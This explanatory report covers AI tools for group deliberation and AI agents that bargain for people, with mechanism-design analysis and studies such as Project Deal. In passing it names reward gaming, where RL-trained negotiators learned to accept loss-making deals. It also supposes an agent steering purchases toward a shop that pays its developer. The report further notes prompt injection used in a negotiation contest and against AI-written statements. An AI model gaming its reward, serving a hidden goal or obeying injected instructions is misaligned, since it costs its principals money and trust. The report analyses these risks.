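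Boehmer and colleagues tested their method on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored better than four simpler methods on all four datasets. However, the scores came from another set of GPT-4o prompts, so they are a model's predictions of what people would think of the statements.

#### Claiming a second statement

A proportional method can reward people for hiding a view that is already sure of a place on the slate. Suppose 30 of the 100 residents want a bus lane and 15 want more trees. The bus lane has enough support for a statement, but the trees don't. If five bus-lane supporters who also like trees write only about trees, the groups become 25 and 20, and both have enough support for a statement. The five gain if they care about the whole slate, and they need only a rough idea of how many people agree with them.

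Fish and colleagues say their process needs protection against malicious input before anyone uses it for important decisions. They suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements alongside the generated slate, and rejecting the slate if one of those statements reveals a violation. This would catch many of the language model's errors, but the five bus-lane supporters who wrote dishonestly could also vote dishonestly.

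### Letting the public draft a model's principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to help write principles for a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. People wrote the statements and cast the votes, and AI was involved only afterwards.

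*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that the model trained on principles from public input performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles. This is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model less capable, but it is little help in judging whether the principles were the ones the public would most want.

The same work points out that the process is a form of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. A proportional slate isn't an easy replacement, since it can include conflicting statements. These work well in a report on public opinion, but a chatbot can't follow two principles that demand opposite answers to the same question.

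Anyone who cares about a principle has reason to recruit allies, vote for it and vote against rival principles, even ones they find acceptable. The people who edit the statements have more influence still. Four of the researchers turned the public's input into the finished principles. If the original statements are published next to the final principles, outsiders can check for changes in wording, but they can't tell from this whether the votes were sincere.

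### Sending an AI delegate to vote

Reading drafts and voting on them takes time that many people don't have. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built *Habermolt*, a public website where AI delegates take part in discussions on people's behalf. Each delegate interviews the person it represents and keeps notes on their views. It can join discussions unprompted, write an opinion, propose statements and rank everyone's proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning proposal from these rankings. By the time of the study, it had hosted 140 discussions with 159 delegates.

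The delegates' opinions sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all the delegates had substantial notes on their principals. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 when delegates wrote from their notes and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their principals about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

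Principals rarely corrected their delegates. Of 91 people whose delegates on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. When a principal does correct the notes, the change affects only future discussions, and earlier opinions and rankings still count.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two language models rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on, though both judged that delegates would recognise them as their own more often than statements from nine other methods. Asking once for a specific statement produced results that scored 3.9 and 2.9 for specificity, but the models judged that delegates would be less likely to recognise these as their own.

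#### Errors that don't cancel

A delegate's mistakes do more harm when other delegates make the same ones. Suppose 55 of 100 people support a proposal, and delegates vote correctly for 90% of them. If the ten errors are split between supporters and opponents in proportion to their numbers, about 54 delegates vote in favour and the proposal still passes. If all ten errors are votes against the proposal on behalf of supporters, only 45 delegates vote in favour and it fails. Having a million voters would make random errors almost irrelevant but would not reduce the effect of shared ones.

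A designer has to check the AI's predicted votes both individually and as group totals. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) has a language model predict each survey respondent's vote from a profile that includes ideology, age and education, then compares the predictions with the votes people reported. It also compares predicted and reported totals within groups, such as racial groups.

Shared errors also give the company that makes the model influence over the result, even if it doesn't want any. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites research in which language models gave left-leaning answers to opinion polls and underrepresented older people's views. The paper also models how a bias in AI-edited messages can grow as people exchange them and form opinions together. Tests for a similar effect in the Habermas Machine trials found no sign that slanted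 statements shifted participants' views. But those participants read the statements and voted themselves, whereas a bias in AI delegates can affect the vote count directly.

Using models from several companies may not make delegates less similar. On Habermolt, delegates that people ran on their own software were just as similar to one another, at 0.747, even though they probably used a wider range of models.

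AI delegates could also vote strategically for the people they represent. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether language models can exploit elections in which a ballot that misstates their preferences would help them, and calculates exactly what each ballot achieves.

#### Fake participants

Anyone who can open several accounts can send several delegates. Making fake accounts convincing used to be laborious because someone had to write comments for each one, but a language model can now give each account a different life story and way of arguing. If 55 people support a proposal and 45 oppose it, 11 fake opponents are enough to defeat it.

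Proportional methods are also vulnerable to fake participants. With 100 real residents and five statements, any 20 residents who agree are guaranteed a statement of their own. Adding 25 fake residents raises that threshold to 25, so the fake residents are guaranteed a statement, while the 20 residents who want parking and the 20 who want a bus lane both lose their guarantee.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found in an experiment that AI agents could change the conventions a human group settled on through many small adjustments. In some conditions the groups converged strongly on vaguer, more abstract expressions, and people resisted the agents' suggestions less. An outsider might not be able to tell such a consensus from one that people had reached without agents.

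Organisers can guard against fake participants better by controlling who takes part than by looking for suspicious text. They can verify that each account belongs to one eligible person, or select participants at random, as was done for the 200-person assembly. Habermolt's experience suggests also requiring principals to confirm their delegates' votes before an important decision, because a delegate whose principal never checks on it behaves much like a fake participant.

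### Tests with people who try to cheat

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who had little reason to misreport, because no law or budget depended on what they said. Published tests with participants who tried to game these procedures are hard to find, though some may exist:

| Procedure | Tests without a reason to cheat | Tests with people trying to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Experiments with 5,734 people | None found |
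| Generative social choice | 200 US residents, on one topic | None found |
| Public drafting of principles | About 1,000 Americans | None found |
| AI delegates | A live website with 159 delegates | None found; one benchmark tests AI voters |

The thesis on prompt injection addresses one kind of attack on AI-written statements. Residents can also exaggerate their views in ordinary prose, which the thesis doesn't cover and no filter for suspicious instructions would catch.

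Researchers could test for manipulation without much difficulty by repeating the Habermas Machine trials and secretly offering one member of some groups a bonus if the final statement moved towards an assigned side. The text analysis that measured the minority's weight could also measure how far the statement moved. Researchers could give some of these members an AI assistant and let them practise over several rounds to see whether help and experience make manipulation easier. Until someone runs such a test, a town could reasonably use these systems to find out what its residents think, but it should hold an ordinary vote before acting on the results.

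## Setting the rules for AI agents that bargain over a price

Agents that buy and sell can offer each other money, unlike most AI delegates that vote, so a designer can use payments to encourage honest reports. But this is hard in a sale between one buyer and one seller, because every euro added to the price moves from the buyer to the seller. The buyer's agent therefore has a reason to understate what the item is worth to the buyer, and the seller's agent to overstate the lowest price the seller would accept. If both do so, they can miss a sale that would have helped both principals.

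People have already begun to delegate such sales. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents closed 186 deals for about seventy people.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose Ben owns a cargo bike that Ada may want to buy. Ben's cost, c, is the lowest price he would accept, and Ada's value, v, is the highest price she would pay. If v is above c, a sale makes them better off by v − c in total, whatever the price. An efficient mechanism would complete every such sale and no others.

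Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism for one buyer and one seller can do this in equilibrium if four conditions hold:

- *Private values*: Ada and Ben each know their own figure, and know only how likely the other's possible figures are. The two figures are independent.
- *Overlapping ranges*: each figure can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
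- *No subsidy*: nobody outside the sale adds money.
- *Free exit*: once they know their own figures, Ada and Ben can each refuse to take part if they expect to lose.

Under the theorem, no bargaining rule can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced at once. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that honesty be the best strategy on average, so requiring a strategyproof rule instead would make the four conditions even harder to meet together.

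The overlap matters because without it a single price is enough. If Ben's cost is never above €400 and Ada's value is never below €500, they can always trade at €450. Costs and values must also vary continuously. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile sale even though the ranges overlap.

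The proof also assumes that each person values an extra euro the same however much they have gained or lost. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that efficient trade becomes possible if people dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. They argue that realistic levels of both can be enough. This exception is more likely to help someone selling a house than a company whose agent buys office chairs.

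### Why honesty costs more than the sale is worth

If Ada values the bike at €600, she could pretend to value it at €590. She would then get the same terms as a €590 buyer and gain €10 more than that buyer from each purchase. To keep her honest, the mechanism has to leave her better off than a €590 buyer by at least €10 times the chance of a sale. For the same reason, it has to leave the €590 buyer better off than a €580 buyer, and so on down the range. Ben can pretend his cost is higher than it is, so the mechanism has to reward him in the same way.

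Suppose Ada's value and Ben's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, in thousands of euros. Under an efficient mechanism, a buyer with value t gets the bike with probability t, the chance that Ben's cost is lower. Adding up the rewards from 0 to v gives v²/2, which averages 1/6 over Ada's possible values. Ben's reward also averages 1/6, so the two rewards for honesty total 1/3 on average. The gains from trade average 1/6 when every worthwhile sale goes ahead. The mechanism is therefore short by 1/6 on average, or about €167 for each pair of traders.

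Myerson and Satterthwaite's general formula for the smallest subsidy is

∫ F(t) · (1 − G(t)) dt

where F(t) is the chance that the seller's cost is below t, G(t) is the chance that the buyer's value is below t, and the integral runs over the overlap between the two ranges. Inside the overlap both factors are positive, so the subsidy can't be zero.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments leave the same shortfall. Ada pays an amount equal to Ben's cost, and Ben receives an amount equal to Ada's value. If Ben's cost is €300 and Ada's value is €700, Ada pays €300, Ben receives €700, and an outsider has to supply the other €400.

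### The best rule without a subsidy

A designer without a subsidy has to give up some sales. A sale between a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c creates a gain of v − c, but allowing it also raises the rewards that the mechanism must give to buyers with higher values and sellers with lower costs. In the example, this adds 1 − v for buyers and c for sellers, a total of 1 − (v − c). The gain therefore covers the added rewards only if v − c is at least 1/2.

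Sales with a gap above 1/2 leave a surplus that can pay for some sales with a smaller gap. The designer should allow those with the largest gaps first, and stop when the average gap among completed sales falls to 1/2. If the smallest allowed gap is k, the average is k + (1 − k)/3, which equals 1/2 when k = 1/4.

So the best rule completes a sale only if Ada's value exceeds Ben's cost by at least €250. The expected gain is €141, about 16% below the €167 expected if every worthwhile sale went through. The rule blocks 44% of worthwhile sales, but only those with the smallest gains.

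A simple bargaining game reaches this limit. Ada, the buyer, and Ben, the seller, each name a price at the same time, and if hers is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, where c is the seller's cost and v is the buyer's value, here in thousands of euros. If Ben's cost is €300 and Ada's value is €800, he asks for €450, she offers €617, and they trade at €533. If his cost is €450 and her value is €600, he asks for €550 and she offers €483, so they don't trade, although they could have shared a gain of €150.

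A simpler rule is to fix the price at €500 and let the sale go ahead if both sides agree to it. Nobody can gain by lying, because reports don't affect the price. This rule yields 1/8, or €125. Letting one side make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer yields the same amount, but most of it goes to the side that makes the offer.

| Rule | When the sale happens | Chance of a sale | Expected gains | Share of full gains |
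|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, with a €167 subsidy | v is above c | 50% | €167 | 100% |
| Both name a price and split the difference | v exceeds c by €250 | 28% | €141 | 84% |
| Fixed price of €500 | v is above €500 and c is below it | 25% | €125 | 75% |

The subsidy is poor value for whoever pays it, because an average of €167 per pair raises the gains from trade by only €26 over the best unsubsidised rule. The rest makes Ada and Ben richer. The fixed price produces €16 less in gains than splitting the difference, but agents don't need to guess what the other side will do.

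### How bad the loss can get

The 16% loss is specific to this example, and the loss can be larger for other ranges. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best unsubsidised rule achieves at least half of the full gains whenever the two figures are independent. They also constructed cases in which no such rule achieves noticeably more than half. Previously, theorists knew only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74% of the full gains.

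To reach that half, the designer must know how likely each value and cost is, and must accept a rule that makes honesty the best choice only on average. Strategyproof rules don't guarantee half of the possible gains. If the buyer's whole payment must go to the seller, every strategyproof rule that leaves neither side worse off is equivalent to a fixed price or a lottery over fixed prices. For some ranges of values, even the best fixed price captures almost none of the possible gains.

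Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, asked whether it could help to charge the buyer more than the seller receives and destroy the difference. It doesn't help under rules that make honesty best only on average, or under strategyproof rules that don't use chance.

Burning money can't help a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance. Suppose such a rule completes a sale when the seller's cost is 1 and the buyer's value is 2, and also when the cost is 5 and the value is 6. It must then complete a sale when the cost is 1 and the value is 6. In that case, the buyer can't pay more than 2, because she could claim a value of 2, and the seller must get at least 5, because he could claim a cost of 5. The rule therefore has a deficit of at least 3, and burning money would only make it larger.

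A rule that uses chance can avoid the deficit by completing the first two sales only some of the time. Babaioff and colleagues show that burning money then lets a strategyproof rule serve several separate groups of traders, which a single price can't do. In some cases both the buyer and the seller gain many times more than they would under any fixed price. But even these rules can't guarantee any fixed share of the full gains. A platform that requires a strategyproof rule should therefore check how its fixed price would perform on past sales.

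### Why better bargainers don't remove the limit

Even two very capable agents cannot be guaranteed to find every worthwhile deal, because the theorem already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly. By the revelation principle, its limit holds in equilibrium for any procedure, even one in which agents exchange thousands of messages.

Both sides can use better agents to calculate better offers. If Ben is selling to Ada and his agent asks for €700, Ada's agent can't be sure whether his cost is €650 or €400. A seller whose cost is €400 has an incentive to pretend it is €650, and a more skilful agent will do this more convincingly.

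If both agents named their true figures and split the difference, they would complete every worthwhile sale, and Ada and Ben would each gain €83 on average, compared with €70 in the equilibrium where both agents shade their figures. But if Ben's agent were honest, Ada's could offer two-thirds of her value instead, raising her average gain to €111 and cutting Ben's to €37.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) lists truthfulness, exact efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation as four properties, and a designer could give up one to keep the rest. But giving up truthfulness doesn't help when agents bargain well, because a rule that lets people lie still has an equilibrium, and the theorem limits what happens in it.

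### What language models do when they bargain

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, April 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. A worthwhile deal existed for only 400 of these. Each agent knew its own price limit but not the other's, and could look up the item's past prices. The seller posted a price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. Binding offers were separate from ordinary messages, so a program could tell exactly what each side had agreed to.

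When a worthwhile deal existed, the models usually found it. Averaged over their opponents, the worst buyer closed 86% of these deals and the best 98%. They divided the gains very unevenly:

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
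| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then made larger concessions to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but closed the fewest deals of any buyer.

These high deal rates don't show that language models can overcome the theorem's limit, because the test was an easy case. For a Craigslist item with past prices between €100 and €200, the seller's cost was drawn from €60 to €90 and the buyer's value from €40 to €210, so when a worthwhile deal existed, the buyer's value was usually well above the seller's cost. A fixed price of €90 would have completed 89% of the worthwhile sales and captured 98% of the gains. The models may also have been far from equilibrium, since a principal whose agent gets 24% of the gains has a good reason to replace it with a tougher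 one.

In the second half of the study, the researchers trained two small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate a stronger model's negotiations. This made them tougher bargainers and roughly doubled their share of the gains in most tests. But when the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, the proportion of worthwhile sales it completed fell from 97% to 49%.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for the gains they won. Deal rates recovered, reaching 99% for the larger seller, but the models' shares of the gains fell back to about where they had started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The part based on gains was zero both when a model walked away and when it accepted a deal at a loss, so the models learned to close deals because doing so could raise a model's score but never lower it.

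This matters because free exit protects a principal only if the agent uses it. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss 2.3% of the time on average, but 11.5% of the time against o3. The smaller trained model did so in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 6.5% after reinforcement learning when it faced an opponent it hadn't trained with. A platform could prevent most of these losses without better models by having ordinary software reject any agreement beyond the principal's limit.

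### Larger markets

The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller. With more traders, each has less influence on the price and so less to gain by lying. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

A rule by the economist Preston McAfee, which Aldridge describes, works even in small markets. Suppose three buyers value a charger at €90, €70 and €60, and three sellers have costs of €20, €35 and €50. All three pairs could trade, for a total gain of €115. McAfee's rule excludes the least valuable pair, the €60 buyer and the €50 seller, and uses their figures to set the prices for the others. The other two buyers pay €60 each, and the other two sellers receive €50 each.

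No trader who stays in can change their own price. The €60 buyer could get a charger only by bidding above €70, and would then pay €70. The rule is strategyproof and leaves €20 over, so it needs no subsidy. It loses €10 of the €115, and in a market with hundreds of traders it would still lose at most one sale.

Even simple traders can do well in such markets. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, but never at a loss, and captured nearly as much of the available gains as human traders did.

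However, the details of the rules matter a great deal when the traders are language models. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten recent models in markets with three buyers and three sellers, where each agent submitted one sealed price and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Unlike McAfee's rule, this one set each pair's price halfway between their bid and ask, so agents could gain by bidding below their true value or asking above their true cost. When agents knew only how the traders ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 agents 97.4%. When the researchers revealed everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. Sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, until many bids were too low to meet the asks. Operators of marketplaces for AI agents should therefore be cautious about publishing what traders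 are willing to pay.

A larger market helps only with goods that have close substitutes. Hundreds of sellers may offer the same charger, but a company that wants to settle a lawsuit can settle only with the person suing it.

### Claims that the other side can check

Easy verification relaxes the first condition, private values. If Ada and Ben could each prove their figures, they could split the gap between them and complete every worthwhile sale. An AI system could make some proofs much easier, for instance by checking a supplier's invoices or a client's budget without showing the documents to the other side.

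Verifying only one side's figure is less helpful. Suppose Ben can prove that the bike is worth €300 to him, but Ada's value could be anywhere from €0 to €1,000. The only way to complete every worthwhile sale without a subsidy is to let her buy it for €300, which leaves Ben with no gain. He would rather keep his records private and ask for more. But if other sellers routinely show their records, Ada may take his refusal as a sign that the bike is worth little to him.

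Ada's value is also harder to prove, because it depends on how much she wants the bike. Her instructions to her agent may state a limit, and a third party could inspect them. But if she knew that someone would inspect them, she could write down a lower limit.

Two sides may split the gains unevenly even when both have full information. Erdogan and colleagues had models bargain over one item for up to six messages. Some pairs knew only that a price existed that would benefit both sides, while others knew both sides' price limits. They scored each agreement from 0, when one side got all the gains, to 1, when the sides shared them equally. With six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered its agreements' average score from 0.89 to 0.17. Its sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second.

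Most of the models handled the information better. When failed negotiations are counted as 0, full information improved the six-message results for seven of the ten models. A platform that verifies both figures could remove the problem for the other three by setting the price itself.

### Commitments that neither side can leave

Binding commitments can relax free exit. Suppose Ada and Ben sign a contract *before* either knows how much the bike will be worth to them. They agree to report their figures later, transfer the bike whenever v is above c, and have Ada pay Ben

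1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

in thousands of euros, whether or not the bike changes hands. This is a version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, so honest reporting is best on average and nobody needs to add money. When they sign, each expects to gain €83.

The contract has to be binding, because one of them will often regret it. If Ada's value turns out to be €200 and Ben's cost €600, she pays €90 and gets nothing. She would want to withdraw whenever her value was below about €408. Such a contract is unattractive for a single bike, but it could suit two companies whose agents trade warehouse space every week, since their gains and losses would tend to even out. The platform could hold a deposit from each company to stop it from leaving after a bad week.

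A commitment to use honest agents is of limited use, because people can still lie to their own agents. Ada and Ben could both agree to use agents that always report the figures they are given, and could let each other inspect the software. But Ada would then have a reason to give her agent a false figure, which it would pass on. She has no such reason when her agent bargains strategically for her.

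### An intermediary that both sides trust

People may tell a neutral AI system things they would never tell each other, but confidentiality alone doesn't solve the problem of private values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof already includes a coordinator who hears both reports in confidence. Even if Ben never learns Ada's value, the coordinator uses her report to decide whether she gets the bike and what she pays, so she still has a reason to understate it. A trusted intermediary relaxes a condition of the theorem only if it can verify the true values or contributes its own money.

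Erdogan and colleagues found that a mediator came close to the largest possible gains when agents traded several kinds of goods. But the researchers gave the mediator the exact values, so nobody had a chance to misreport them.

An intermediary can do more when a deal involves more than the price. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair had agreed on terms, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and suggested a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it. In 65 of 75 pairs, both people accepted. The revisions added terms such as a payment schedule or help with the transfer, and left the price unchanged in 73 pairs. Average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among people who had no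 intermediary. Some of the difference may come from the attention people received in the interviews, which the other group didn't have.

People could safely be open because they had settled the price first. A buyer who needs the domain by next week hides her deadline while the price is unsettled. Once both sides have agreed on a price that can change only if both consent, she can mention the deadline and get a faster transfer. But the method can't recover sales that failed over the price, because it starts only after the two sides have reached a deal.

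*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports similar evidence. AI mediators suggested trade-offs more often than human mediators did, and sellers did better with an AI mediator in disputes with a lot of room for trade-offs. These findings don't contradict the theorem, which covers a single item and a price.

### Brokers who keep the difference

A broker may also want to make money from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out which rule earns a broker the most. In the bike example, the broker completes a sale under this rule only if Ada's value exceeds Ben's cost by at least €500. The broker can charge Ada Ben's cost plus €500, and pay Ben Ada's value minus €500. If Ada's value is €900 and Ben's cost is €200, Ada pays €700, Ben receives €400 and the broker keeps €300.

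This rule is strategyproof, leaves neither side worse off and needs no subsidy, so it would pass most checks on a mechanism. But it completes only a quarter of the worthwhile sales. The expected gains fall to €83, half the full amount, and the broker takes half of that. Ada and Ben together get €42, compared with €141 if they split the difference without a broker.

Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin (2026), in *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker*, studied a broker who has seen only one earlier buyer's value and one earlier seller's cost. The broker offers the buyer the higher of the two figures as a price and offers the seller the lower. If buyers' values and sellers' costs follow the same distribution, this achieves at least 7/24 of the full gains from trade, or about 29%. A platform that takes no margin can guarantee half by using a single earlier figure as the price for both sides. Hajiaghayi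 and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on brokers who know the whole distribution and maximise profit, for whom no comparable guarantee exists.

Limiting what a broker knows doesn't always help the traders, though. In the bike example, total gains are only €50 when the broker has one earlier figure from each side, compared with €83 when it is fully informed. How the broker is paid matters more than what it knows. A company that runs AI agents for both buyers and sellers could charge a fixed fee for each completed sale instead of keeping the difference between the two prices. It would then have no reason to block sales whose gains could cover the fee, although sales with smaller gains would still be lost.

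## Checking that an AI agent represents its principal well

Bargaining theory assumes that each side knows what a deal is worth to it and tries to gain as much as it can. A principal who bargains through an AI agent can't assume that the agent knows what a deal is worth to the principal, or that it will try to gain as much as it can for them.

Suppose Ada would pay up to €700 for a cargo bike, and the seller would accept as little as €500. A good agent might buy it for €580, which gains her €120. She could lose some or all of that gain in three ways. The agent might misunderstand what she wants, perhaps because she didn't say she has two children to carry, and buy her a racing bike. It might understand her but bargain worse than the seller's agent, and pay €670. Or it might pursue a goal other than hers, and buy a similar bike for €670 from a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission.

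Ada pays €670 in both of the last two cases, but they need different remedies. A more capable model would bargain better, although an agent that favours the shop may only get better at justifying buying there. Interviewing Ada for longer would not solve either problem.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let people trade real belongings through agents for a week in December 2025. The company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled, and closed deals on Slack without consulting their principals.

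Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market was real. It was one of the all-Opus markets, and its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey.

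The same people offered the same things in every market, so Anthropic could compare the two models directly. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Comparison | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
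| Price when selling, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost its principal about 12 or 13% of that per item. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A higher price helps the seller as much as it hurts the buyer, so these price gaps are transfers between colleagues, and only the missing deals could have made the group as a whole worse off.

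#### What the participants noticed

People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't normally find out that another agent would have got $65. An average near 4 could also result from unfair deals that favoured different sides.

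The survey also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This difference is not statistically significant, but if two-thirds of all users preferred their Opus results, a comparison of 28 people would detect that preference only 38% of the time.

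Nearly half the participants (46%) said they would pay for an agent like this. But satisfaction is a poor way to compare agents if people can't see what a better one would have achieved.

#### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked for friendly agents and others for tough ones, but the choice had no significant effect on the results. Sellers who asked for tough agents got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for tough agents paid $0.56 more on average (p = 0.778).

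Instructions may still matter despite these results. The buyers' figure implies a margin of error of about $3.90 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as using Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways. A 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Anthropic cites, found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance.

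Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes an international competition in which people designed prompts for negotiating agents. Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but reached deadlock more often, while warmer agents tended to get better outcomes. Some entrants also did well by using prompt injection, so an agent that bargains with strangers needs protection against instructions hidden in the other side's messages.

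#### Limits of the experiment

The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading mostly cheap items with colleagues they would see again. One wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic tested only its own models, and both markets with Haiku agents were simulations, so nobody carried out the sales used to compare the 44 items. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder, which could widen the gap between strong and weak agents. They might also supervise their agents more closely.

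The experiment also wasn't designed to measure how well the agents understood people. One participant's agent judged his taste correctly but made a useless purchase, because it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### What a five-minute chat leaves out

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) directly measured how well agents understood their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The employees and their agents also ranked ten books separately, and their rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs.

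Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but a random ranking would agree on 50% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Some of this improvement may not come from the conversation. If people's tastes overlap, an agent could beat chance by putting popular books first, without knowing anything about its principal.

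The agents traded well, and Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Skilful trading can't make up for this. Suppose Ada brings a memoir and Ben a fantasy novel, and each would rather keep their own book. If each agent believes its principal prefers the other book, the agents will swap them, and Ada and Ben will both end up with a book they like less. Better negotiating skills would only make this swap more likely.

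A longer interview would help, but it might have to be very long. Ten books can come in 3,628,800 orders, so an agent that asks only yes-or-no questions could need 22 or more answers to learn one person's full ranking. It needs far fewer if it waits for an offer and asks only about that trade. Asking Ada whether she would swap her memoir for this novel would have prevented her loss.

The agents in Project Deal couldn't ask such questions, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. But asking only helps if principals pay attention. On Habermolt, the site where AI delegates debate and vote, few people corrected what their delegates had written.

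Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. These results are stronger evidence than Project Deal's because repeated runs average out luck and Anthropic chose the instructions itself.

### What a better model is worth

Bergemann and colleagues at Yale ran 15,000 simulated negotiations, which show how far results can differ when only the model changes. All five models had the same instructions, which included expert bargaining advice and an order never to accept a loss. When buying from o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 11.6% of the gains from trade on average, while another copy of o3 won 32.3%. If an item were worth €200 to the buyer and €80 to the seller, those shares of the €120 gain would be about €14 and €39.

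Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker buyer, did worst when its principal had little to spend. It won 17% of the gains when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, while o3 won between 44% and 50% whatever the limit. Someone who tests an agent on a few expensive purchases could therefore overestimate how well it will do on cheap ones.

Yale publicised the study in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). But the five models date from 2025, so their ranking is of little use to a buyer now. The size of the gaps between them is more useful, because a buyer still has to choose among models of different strengths.

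#### An arms race between principals

Much of what a better agent wins comes from the other side. Suppose Ada and Ben have equally good agents and split €120 evenly. If Ada pays €10 for a better agent and wins €80, she is €10 ahead and Ben has lost €20. If Ben then buys the same agent, they go back to €60 each, minus the €10 each paid.

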